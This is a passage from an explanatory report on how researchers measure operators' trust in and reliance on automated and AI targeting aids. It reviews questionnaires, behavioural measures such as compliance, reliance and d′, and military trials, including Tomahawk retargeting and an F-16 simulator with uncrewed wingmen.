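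The two factors could also come from the wording and order of the items. The five distrust items are all negatively worded and come first on the form. People who skim, or who dislike agreeing with harsh statements, would answer those five alike for reasons unrelated to distrust, and factor analysis can't separate that effect from distrust itself. As a precaution, Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of 604 forms, including some on which people gave the same answer to all twelve items, agreeing equally that the system was deceptive and that it was reliable. A version with the items shuffled and some of them reworded would be a better test.

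Wright and colleagues also scored trust and distrust separately in a study of 20 people who classified possible threats with an agent's help. In one condition, the agent showed its reasoning and filled in what it had inferred from the person's input. In another, participants had to complete the missing reasoning themselves. When they did, average trust was lower (4.50 out of 7, compared with 5.16) and average distrust was higher (2.55, compared with 2.14). The researchers see this as a reason to score the two separately. However, separate scoring made the result weaker here. The difference between conditions was clearly significant on the combined score (p < 0.01), but only marginal on the trust items alone (p < 0.06) and not significant on the distrust items.

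A trial team loses little by reporting both subscores alongside the total. If new software raises an operator's trust and distrust scores by five points each, the total doesn't change, and a team that reported only the total would miss that she now has stronger opinions in both directions.

### TOAST and the problem of the sneaky machine

Soldiers and pilots can find it strange to rate the "integrity" of a missile-warning system. According to a lecture abstract in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, existing scales treat systems like people and attribute intent to fairly simple decision processes. Operators disliked answering such questions, and data quality suffered.

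Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses therefore developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which has nine items and avoids this kind of language. Four items cover understanding (whether operators think they know what the system does and how), and five cover performance (whether they think it does its job well). Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the scale on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian sample, and found the same two factors in both. Scores on these factors also significantly predicted scores on theoretically related constructs, which the researchers regard as clear evidence of criterion validity.

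That is good evidence that TOAST belongs with other measures of similar ideas, but weaker evidence about what operators will do at a console. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, go further and recommend TOAST for any person using any system, including for predicting misuse (relying on a system too much) and disuse (not using a system that would help). A team using TOAST this way should first check that the scores predict how its own operators respond to the system's right and wrong recommendations.

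TOAST's separate understanding score is probably its most useful part for a weapon trial. An operator who rates performance high and understanding low is saying that the software works but that she doesn't know how or when it might fail. She can also be wrong about her own understanding. If she believes that the software checks every identification against a live transponder signal when it sometimes uses old reports, her understanding score will still be high. Her mistake would show up in her answers to probe questions about how the software works, but not in her TOAST scores.

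General questionnaires may also miss things that matter in a particular setting, so the US Army has begun to develop a questionnaire specifically for lethal autonomous systems. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* that researchers have traditionally studied trust in automation as the one-way attitude of a person supervising a machine in a single context. They are testing an instrument for AI systems that people work with more closely.

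### Three surveys about one robot

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a US Army Research Laboratory experiment that used several trust surveys at once. In it, 45 college students monitored a simulated robot vehicle travelling with soldiers on foot. The students watched an icon follow a fixed route on a map and answered questions about what the vehicle was doing and why, but they couldn't control it.

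The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each of three displays. Group 1 saw coloured icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. Group 2 also saw zones on the map that helped or endangered the vehicle, such as areas of possible shelling, so they could work out why its state changed. Group 3 saw all of this, plus the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

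Before and after the task, the students filled in an 11-item version of the Jian scale and a 14-item version of a scale by Kristin Schaefer, on which respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave as desired. After the task, they also filled in a 16-item adaptation of the Jian scale with separate questions about gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out.

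| Average score | Group 1 (status) | Group 2 (plus reasons) | Group 3 (plus predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-item Jian, before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| 11-item Jian, after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Schaefer, before | 65.6 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Schaefer, after | 65.3 | 79.0 | 73.0 |

On the 11-item Jian scale, the change in trust differed significantly between displays (p = 0.045). Trust rose only in group 2, but no two groups differed significantly in follow-up comparisons. The Schaefer scale showed no significant effect (p = 0.68). On the 16-item survey, group 2 scored highest for gathering information, analysing it and making decisions, and practically tied with group 3 for carrying decisions out. Group 1 scored lowest on all four. Boyce and colleagues give only averages for this survey, without significance tests.

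The results of the first two surveys are more alike than their p-values make them look. On both, group 2's scores rose by between three and four points while the other groups' scores fell slightly. With 15 people in a group, a small difference in the spread of answers can easily determine which result is significant.

The 16-item survey makes group 3 look more trusting than group 1, but the before-and-after scores show that neither group gained any trust from the task. This is probably because the groups differed before the task. On the Schaefer scale, groups 2 and 3 were already eight to ten points above group 1 when they had rated only a picture of the robot. A survey given only at the end can't separate that initial difference from the effect of the display.

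Boyce and colleagues conclude that easy-to-understand displays increased trust, but they consider the experiment more of a pilot study because the sample was small. Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, and on the awareness questions that all three groups could answer, no single comparison was significant. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students in group 3 named the current status icons and none named the predictions.

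All three surveys were altered versions of published scales. This is common, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing the components of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. Even the original Schaefer scale had little validation, scoring only 31% on the checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024).

### Why trust can't rise by 20%

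Trust questionnaires don't have a ratio scale, so a programme manager can't use one to report that a new display raised trust by 20%. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing being measured, as zero kilograms means no weight. On the 16-item survey, the students in group 1 scored −2.8 for making decisions because the researchers subtracted the distrust answers from the trust answers. The negative score doesn't mean that the students had less than no trust.

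The percentage change in a trust score also depends on how the researchers number the response options. Group 2's average on the 11-item scale rose from 57.2 to 60.67, an increase of 6.1%. If the researchers had numbered the options from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, every total would have been 11 points lower, and the same answers would have given an increase of 7.5%.

A team needs at least an interval scale to compare the sizes of changes in trust. If it reports that trust rose twice as much with one display as with another, it is assuming that moving from 2 to 3 on "dependable" is as large a change in attitude as moving from 6 to 7. Bolton and colleagues' doubts about individual NASA-TLX ratings also apply to trust ratings. If one operator's ratings show only order, the team can report that she trusted the new display more than the old one, but not how much more.

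A careful report would give the average change in points, the range of the scale and the spread of answers to each item. "The average rose by 3.5 points on a scale from 11 to 77" is less impressive than a percentage, but it doesn't depend on how the questionnaire's designers numbered the answer boxes.

### Trust needs something to match

Suppose two crews both score 75 out of 84 on the Jian scale, but one crew's software identifies 98% of aircraft correctly and the other's identifies 70%. The first crew's trust is probably deserved, while the second's could lead to deaths. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust, which may mean lowering trust. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground because its crew kept trusting an automatic navigation system that had failed.

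| | Software is usually right in these conditions | Software is often wrong in these conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Calibrated: the crew accepts sound proposals without much delay | Too much trust: the crew approves wrong proposals |
| Low trust | Too little trust: the crew ignores sound warnings or wastes time rechecking them | Calibrated: the crew checks each proposal or works without the software |

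The same score can therefore be good in one column and bad in the other. The Army robot experiment doesn't show which column its students were in, because the researchers varied the display and not the robot's reliability, so Group 2's extra trust may have been an improvement or a mistake.

To place a crew in the table, a team has to know how often the software is right, which is easy to work out in a simulator. It also needs trust and reliability in the same units, because a trust score of 75 out of 84 can't be compared directly with a reliability of 70%. The Schaefer scale comes closer because operators answer in percentages. A more direct method is to ask the operator how many of the next 100 identifications she expects to be correct. If she says 90 and the software gets 70 right, she is overestimating it by 20 percentage points. Her estimate is only one part of trust, but it is the part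 that can be checked against the software's measured reliability.

The team should ask about each kind of target separately. Suppose a scenario has equal numbers of jets and small drones, and the software correctly identifies 95% of the jets and 55% of the drones. An operator who expects it to be right 75% of the time for both has an overall error of zero. But she trusts it 20 points too little on jets and 20 points too much on drones, so she may approve a bad proposal about a drone while rechecking a good one about a jet.

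A trial can also test whether trust follows reliability, much as Jian and colleagues proposed. The team runs some scenarios with the software working normally and others with it deliberately degraded, without telling the crews which is which. If trust scores fall in the degraded runs, the crews have probably noticed the change. If the scores stay the same, either the crews missed the change or the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect its effect on trust, and the team will have to look at how the crews used the software to find out which.

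## How can trust be read from what operators do?

A team can use the console log to see how crews treated the software without interrupting them or asking their opinion. But the team still has to infer trust from the logged actions, which nearly always have possible causes other than trust.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found nine behavioural measures of trust in use. It describes the difficulty of inferring trust from behaviour as an example of psychology's "inverse problem", reasoning backwards from behaviour to its cause. An operator who distrusts the software may still follow it because she is overloaded or poorly trained. People also tend to become more self-reliant as risk rises, so an operator may override good software because the stakes are high.

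### What the log can count

Two of the nine measures are poorly suited to weapon trials. In the first, the economic trust game, a participant sends money to a machine partner that may triple it, and the amount sent is the measure of trust. The second, the combined performance of person and machine, indicates trust only if the machine never makes a mistake. The measures in this table are more useful. The rival explanations come from the air-defence case.

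| Measure | Usual reading | What else could produce the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate: share of proposals the operator follows | High means trust | The software is usually right and she reached the same answer herself; she had no time to do anything else |
| Override rate: share she rejects | High means distrust | She caught real errors; she rejects a few out of habit; her orders say to hold fire when in doubt |
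| Compliance: acting when the system raises an alarm | High means trust in alarms | Missing a real attack would cost far more than a false alarm; orders require a response |
| Reliance: holding back when there is no alarm | High means trust in silence | She is busy elsewhere; nothing is happening |
| Decision time: seconds from proposal to answer | Short means trust | A deadline; long practice; an obvious case |
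| Response time: seconds to react to an event that the software should handle | Long means too much trust | Tiredness; distraction; an awkward control |
| Checking: how often and how long she looks at source data | Little checking means trust | She remembers the data; she has no time; checking is a fixed drill |
| Takeovers: how often she switches to manual control | Many mean distrust | She has time to spare; she wants practice; her commander told her to |
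| Change of mind: switching to the system's answer after giving her own | Frequent switching means trust | She was guessing the first time |

Trust can shorten some of an operator's reaction times and lengthen others. If she approves a proposal from the software in two seconds, a researcher would usually take this as a sign of trust. If the software misses an incoming aircraft and she takes twenty seconds to notice, that is also a sign of trust, because she wasn't watching for something she expected the software to catch. A team would therefore learn very little from the average of all her reaction times. Kohn and colleagues add that the evidence on response time is mixed, and that some researchers advise caution in using it.

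Takeovers depend on the operator's confidence in herself as well as her trust in the machine. Kohn and colleagues describe work suggesting that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator who takes over more often in the second week may therefore trust the software no less than before and only have become better at the job.

Checking seems the most promising of these measures for a weapon trial, because an operator who opens the identification page has at least had the chance to assess the evidence. Some researchers add a penalty for each check, such as a 30-second delay, so that people check only when they feel they need to. Otherwise an operator may check out of boredom, and Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people check more when they have too little to do. But if the penalty is too high, she may stop checking even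 when she distrusts the system.

A team can't tell from an agreement rate in a single condition whether crews trusted the software, were short of time or were obeying orders. It can test some of these explanations by changing one cause at a time. Suppose crews follow 97% of proposals when they have eight seconds to decide. If agreement drops to 88% in similar scenarios with sixty seconds, the shorter time limit probably accounted for about nine percentage points of the original agreement. The team could also vary the orders, telling some crews that the software's label is authoritative and others that it is only advice.

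### Alarms and silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance. The distinction matters because a warning system's alarms can be much more or less accurate than its silence. Suppose a system watches 20 attackers and 180 harmless aircraft, and raises the alarm for 19 of the attackers and 45 of the harmless aircraft. Only 19 of its 64 alarms are right, about 30%, but when it stays silent it is right 135 times out of 136. A sensible operator would be suspicious of the alarms but confident in the silence, and a single score for "trust in the system" would hide that difference.

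Statisticians call the first proportion the positive predictive value and the second the negative predictive value. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the positive value and reliance only on the negative one. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested whether people behave this way. In a task resembling luggage screening, sixty students looked for a threat, the digit 3, in blurred grids of nine digits shown for two seconds each. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat" appeared before each grid, and the students knew that the cues could be wrong.

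The researchers needed a score that separated following the cue from what the person would have done anyway. They used the threshold from signal detection theory, which describes how much evidence a person needs before saying "threat":

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means that the person says "threat" more readily. The two measures compare this threshold with the one from the blocks without cues:

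compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

Both are zero if the cue makes no difference. This baseline improves on an agreement rate, because an operator who would have fired on every track without the software isn't complying with it when she fires.

Compliance was much the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as Meyer's analysis predicts. But students relied on the green cues when the red ones were right 95% of the time, and showed no reliance on them when the red ones were right only 75% of the time, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both cases. Each comparison involved only about 30 people, so finding no effect on compliance is weaker evidence than finding one on reliance. Still, a trial team should expect false alarms to do more than waste responses. Crews who are tired of them may also start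 searching areas that the software has correctly reported as clear.

The students would have done better if they had followed every cue. In the conditions with weaker cues, this would have given a d′ of 1.93, but the students averaged 1.64 and 1.46 in the two blocks with cues. In the conditions with better cues, it would have given 3.03, but they averaged 2.05 and 2.39. They gave too little weight to cues that were more accurate than their own eyes.

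### Three operators and 200 tracks

Agreement rates are a poor measure of how well an operator decides. In an invented example, software labels 100 tracks "engage" and 100 "hold", and gets 10 wrong in each group. This means 90 of the "engage" tracks and 10 of the "hold" tracks are valid targets.

Operator A follows 88 of the 90 correct labels in each group and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. Operator B follows 89 of the correct labels and 9 of the wrong ones. Operator C rejects 10% of the labels at random, so she follows 81 of the correct labels and 9 of the wrong ones.

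A's agreement rate is (88 + 2) out of 100, or 90%. Her decisions are right when she follows a correct label or rejects a wrong one, so her accuracy is (88 + 8) out of 100, or 96%. To calculate d′, the team has to count what she fired on. She engaged 88 valid targets that the software had labelled "engage" and 8 that it had wrongly labelled "hold", which makes 96 hits out of 100. She also engaged 2 invalid targets because she followed a wrong label and 2 more because she rejected a correct one, which makes 4 false alarms out of 100. Then

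d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.04) = 1.75 − (−1.75) = 3.50

The same steps give the other columns:

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels followed | 90% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Valid targets engaged (of 100) | 96 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Invalid targets engaged (of 100) | 4 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| d′ | 3.50 | 2.56 | 1.83 | 2.56 |

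Operators A and C follow the software equally often, but C fires on more than four times as many invalid targets. B gets the same results as the software would alone, because two of her four overrides correct a mistake and the other two introduce one.

C's overall d′ of 1.83 comes entirely from the software, because she pays no attention to the tracks. To see what each operator added, the team can calculate d′ using only tracks that the software labelled the same way. Among the tracks labelled "engage", A fired on 88 of 90 valid targets and 2 of 10 invalid ones, so her d′ is z(0.978) − z(0.2), or about 2.85. B's is about 1.0, and C's is zero because she fired on 90% of the valid targets and 90% of the invalid ones.

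The compliance formula also separates A from C when the team applies it to the "engage" labels. Assuming that all three operators would have had a threshold of zero without the software, A scores 0.58, C scores 1.28 and B scores 1.78. A scores lowest because she mostly resisted the label when it was wrong. The "hold" labels give the same figures for reliance, because the example is symmetrical.

It takes a lot of data to get results this clear. Even with 200 tracks, the 95% margin of error on the overall d′ is roughly ±0.6 for A and ±0.5 for B. B's within-group figure of 1.0 depends on four overrides and is barely distinguishable from zero. If the software were 98% accurate, 200 tracks would include only four wrong labels, and an operator who rejected labels at random as often as C would catch at least one of them about a third of the time. Analysts also have to adjust perfect scores, usually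 by subtracting half a case, because z of 100% is infinite.

Seeding more errors gives the team more data but changes the behavior it is measuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that sees twenty wrong labels in an afternoon may start checking carefully, then relax when the fielded software makes no mistakes for a week. The team could spread the errors over many sessions, which is slow and expensive, or accept that its estimate of how often crews catch errors is probably too high.

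A high within-group d′ rules out obedience and random rejection as full explanations for an operator's choices, but it doesn't show that she weighed the evidence for each track. For example, if most of the wrong labels were on small drones, she could score well by rejecting every label on a drone.

### Changing one's mind after advice

An operator's agreement with the software is an ambiguous sign of trust because she may have reached the same answer by herself. Testers can resolve this ambiguity by asking for her answer before showing her the software's, then letting her change her mind. If she switches to the software's answer, its advice was probably the reason.

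Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) used this measure with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to identify it. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or still being in training. They set at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they had described the adviser.

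People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. They switched more often when the adviser supposedly had extensive training. When the algorithm gave the advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

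The curve describes willingness to follow advice better than it describes automation bias, because switching was often the right thing to do. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task and hears that the adviser has been extensively tested has a good reason to switch. Participants in the control condition received no advice but also had no chance to change their answers, so the experiment can't show how many people would have switched without advice if given a second look.

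In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the algorithm's answer against the picture, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the algorithm was right. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that, when the advice was wrong, the public followed it in 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%. Cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when it had extensive training.

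The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years later than the public did, and were much better at the task in practice (77% correct, compared with 52%). The model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets and students in Sweden or Japan. The overall switching rates in the text are also about half those in the summary tables, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

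Kahn and colleagues appear to have overcounted how often people rejected correct advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more inclined to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, and their count was 1,592. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and advice from the algorithm in about 45% of rounds, would have produced only about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the algorithm agreed with the participant. They therefore seem to have included trials in which it agreed. If so, many of the supposed rejections were people keeping a correct answer that the algorithm had just confirmed.

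In a weapon trial, asking the operator for her answer before she sees the label would also change her job, because she would have to look at the track, which she might not otherwise do. The measure is therefore better for studying how advice affects people than for finding out whether a crew normally checks the track.

### Do questionnaires predict what people do?

Trust questionnaires don't predict behaviour well enough for a team to use them interchangeably with behavioural measures. Kohn and colleagues report that the two kinds of measure correlate, and that both change when a system becomes more or less reliable, but that they don't match closely, partly because they measure different things.

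The cadet study is a recent test in a military setting. Participants rated seven statements about AI, such as whether it is dangerous or more accurate than humans. Their scores did not significantly predict whether they followed the algorithm's wrong advice. This is a fairly weak test of trust scales in general, because participants rated AI as a whole rather than the algorithm advising them, and did so after the task.

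Horowitz and Kahn conclude from the larger survey that people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to follow its advice. Their graph of switching rates partly supports this, although the relationship isn't a straight line. But in their regressions the AI attitude score has a negative coefficient, which implies that people who liked AI more switched less, unless a high score means a worse opinion of AI. At best, attitude explains a small part of the difference between people who switched and people who didn't.

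Questions about a specific system should predict operators' reliance on it better than questions about AI or machines in general. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI. In its design, participants rate their trust after each decision, and the researchers check whether that rating predicts what participants do the next time the AI disagrees with them. A trial team could copy this design, since the rating and the behaviour are moments apart and concern the same system.

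Research outside the military shows that people can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts. Similarly, an air-defence operator might trust the intelligence officer more than the software but rely on the software's label because it is already on her screen, whereas asking the officer takes a radio call.

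Some studies compare trust scores only with other questionnaire answers, even though they seem to connect trust with behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. People don't always do what they intend, especially when they have eight seconds to decide. *Beyond AI Literacy* argues that reliance is appropriate when trust changes with evidence of the system's performance and the person's actions suit the risk.

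Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to pair behavioural measures with self-reports. If both fall after the software starts making mistakes, operators have probably lost trust in it. If agreement with the software stays at 97% but trust ratings fall sharply, the crew probably felt they had no alternative, and the team should examine the time limit and the orders before treating the agreement as evidence in the software's favour.

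### Following trust from minute to minute

A questionnaire at the end of a half-hour run gives one number for a period in which trust may have fallen and recovered several times. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) think this is one reason why questionnaires and behaviour correlate poorly. They designed a numerical trust rating that operators can change at any time during the task.

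They tried it with 28 people, of whom 11 had served in the military and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person supervised simulated drones in four 12-minute missions to find survivors of a tornado and deliver food, water and medical supplies. Two missions had four drones, and the other two had eight drones and an area about twice as large. The software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good and poor recommendations without notifying the operator. A poor path might send a drone outside the search area or through smoke that could damage it.

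The interface showed recommendations two to four at a time, and operators had to click on one to see its path before accepting or rejecting it individually. Without viewing a path, they could also reject the whole list or press "accept" and let the software pick one at random. After a minute without a response, the log recorded the recommendations as ignored. A team can therefore distinguish an operator who viewed a path and approved it from one who approved one without looking, which an agreement rate would not show. An ignored list is harder to interpret, because the operator may have distrusted it or been busy with another drone.

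Hartzler and colleagues report that behaviour indicating high trust was more common when operators had given high ratings. The ratings also correlated with operators' confidence in the recommendations. Missions with more drones had significantly worse outcomes. The link between ratings and behaviour is encouraging, but either could still have other explanations. For example, an operator who has just accepted a path may raise her rating to match her choice.

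Because the advice alternated between good and poor, a team can also check how quickly the ratings change when the quality of the advice changes. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to summarise such a record as the area under the trust curve, compared with the system's reliability over the same period. They also describe a simpler method, in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This interrupts them less, but each answer is relative to the last, so a missed report can make the rest of the record inaccurate.

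Operators in a real engagement may have no time to adjust a rating, so some researchers try to infer trust continuously from behaviour. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a simulated search for enemies, bombs and trapped civilians, built to log how people use and monitor two groups of autonomous agents. It is meant to measure trust in a single agent, in its group and in the whole team, since an operator might stop trusting one agent but still trust the others.

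In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model that estimates trust after each decision. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, while a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. In the model, a person's trust is always either high or low, but nobody can observe it directly. The model updates the probability of each state based on what the person does, whether the robot's last recommendation was right and how much information the robot provides.

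Suppose, with invented figures, that operators with high trust follow 95% of recommendations and operators with low trust follow 60%. If an operator is at first equally likely to have high or low trust, following one recommendation raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. Rejecting one instead lowers it from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. A rejection moves the estimate far more because operators with high trust rarely reject recommendations.

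Akash and colleagues used such estimates to adjust how much information the robot gave people, and reported that this improved the joint performance of person and robot. In their model, trust affects only whether people follow advice, and workload affects only how quickly they respond. These assumptions simplify the calculation, but Kohn and colleagues' review gives reasons to doubt them, since workload can change compliance and trust can change decision time.

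People in the armour task may also reject the robot's advice to save time, not because they distrust it. Searching a building takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but a person in light armour who meets gunmen loses another 20 seconds. Light armour therefore takes 3 + 20p seconds on average, where p is the probability of gunmen, and heavy armour is faster whenever p is above 20%. If the robot's reports of an empty building are right 75% of the time, there is a 25% chance of gunmen, so someone who trusts the robot exactly as much as it deserves should still reject its advice to wear light armour. Similarly, an air-defence operator might refuse to fire because she has noticed an airliner behind the target. The model would lower its estimate of her trust, although her opinion of the software may not have changed.

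## What have trials with armed systems found?

Published trials with armed systems range from a paper test for future missile controllers to live fire with drones and four-legged robots. Most measured trust, speed or hits. In two trials, researchers also deliberately gave people wrong recommendations, which comes closest to testing whether a decision depended on the operator's own reading of the evidence.

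### Retargeting Tomahawks on paper

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. The Navy wanted a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, that controllers could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike and keep some circling until a new target appeared, such as an enemy missile launcher that had just begun transmitting. Someone would then have to decide within minutes which missile to divert.

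Because nobody did this job yet, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps of the decision in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* and asked how much of each step software should take over. They used an established scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person gets no help. At level 4, the software suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, the person has only a limited time to veto the option before the software carries it out, and at level 10 the software decides everything and ignores the person.

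Finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead is a long search that follows fixed rules, so Cummings and Guerlain thought software could do it at level 7, where it acts and then informs the operator. Choosing the best of those missiles is harder to automate, because the choice may depend on information the software doesn't have. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, which would be a reason to hold a particular missile back.

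Researchers tested 64 engineering undergraduates to find out whether software should recommend a missile. Six others had failed a quiz on the symbols after an hour and a half of training. Each student worked through two scenarios, with a spoken briefing, a map on a projector and a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to redirect each missile. The student circled an answer while another student timed the decision with a stopwatch. In one scenario, the table also ranked the three best missiles with shaded circles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because the ranking couldn't take extra intelligence into account.

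Students decided significantly faster with the ranking than without it, while their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.222). When they had the ranking, they made significantly more errors if it was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.024), but decided about as quickly in both cases. Students who noticed that the intelligence contradicted the ranking would probably have needed extra time to resolve the conflict, so many may not have noticed.

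The experiment doesn't show how often people accepted bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain give the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart, and a student who answered wrongly could have picked a third missile that was neither correct nor the software's choice. A scenario with contradictory intelligence may also be harder with or without a ranking. The statistical test is a poor fit too, because it is meant for paired answers from the same people, but each student apparently saw either a right ranking or a wrong one. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the result doesn't establish cause and effect.

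They still acted on the result by removing the software's recommendations from the next prototype. They kept its search for usable missiles, so the controller would see every candidate and choose unaided. This was a cautious response to a test with students and printed tables, but the test was cheap and came early enough to change the design.

Cummings later simulated the controller's job on two screens, one showing a map of missiles and targets, and used this kind of task to measure how much instant messages interfered with controlling the missiles. That experiment was about distraction, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence on wrong recommendations.

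### Wrong confidence scores in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, ran a more realistic test of wrong advice. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet that controlled four uncrewed wingmen, autonomous aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter. Half of the participants were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

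Participants had to destroy enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, and they had to attack the real targets and dismiss the decoys. The software combined readings from the four aircraft into a confidence score for each track. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. An experimenter made some scores misleading. Participants who doubted a score could check it against the readings from each aircraft.

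Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, in varying order. In two missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to fly around them, which was meant to raise workload. The last column below shows the calculated accuracy of a hypothetical participant who followed every recommendation without checking.

| Mission | Recommendations on the five tracks | Accuracy with blind approval |
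|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | 40% |
| 2 | All right | 100% |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | 60% |
| 4 | All wrong | 0% |

This follows the order in Scielzo and Lin's results. Their design table describes missions 3 and 4 differently, but the trust ratings fit the version in the results.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet throughout each mission, using the adjustable rating that Hartzler and colleagues had tried with rescue drones. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where most recommendations were right, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, where most were wrong. Trust depended heavily on the first few recommendations, and a change in quality later in the mission made no significant difference.

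Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in missions 2 and 3. Scielzo and Lin take this as support for their hypothesis that people perform better with good recommendations. But someone who approved every recommendation would also have been much more accurate in those missions, with 80% correct compared with 20% in missions 1 and 4.

The fall in compliance is better evidence that participants were not approving everything. However, they may not have found the errors by examining the sensor readings. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether the track had been a target. Anyone who had just bombed two decoys on the software's advice would doubt its third score without looking at any evidence about that track. A pilot in combat may learn much later, or never, that a target was a decoy.

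A more informative analysis would count how many participants rejected the first wrong score in each mission, and how many of those had opened the individual readings before doing so. The researchers recorded what participants did on the tablet, so they may already have the data.

Scielzo and Lin found that scores on the Schaefer trust questionnaire correlated with accuracy (0.41) and compliance (0.48). These figures combine missions with good and bad software. Good software raises trust, compliance and accuracy together, so the correlations don't show that trust improved performance. The rating on the tablet had no significant correlation with performance, although they write in their discussion that the two were related.

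Their workload results are weaker still. In mission 1, participants with higher NASA-TLX scores complied less and identified fewer tracks correctly, but this wasn't true in the other missions. The researchers suspect that avoiding the boats wasn't demanding enough. They also lost much of the data from the wrist sensors, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. The study was an internal project of CAE USA, where both researchers work and where Scielzo had helped to validate the tablet rating, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

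DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also measured pilots' trust in AI during its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to Scielzo and Lin, it inferred trust from how pilots used the AI's interface and where they looked. A pilot who keeps looking at the interface may distrust the AI, or may just find the display hard to read.

### Live gunnery at Fort Carson

Researchers decide when the software fails in a simulator, but failures in real machines tend to be unplanned. In the US Army's trials, such unplanned failures affected both the results and the soldiers' opinions.

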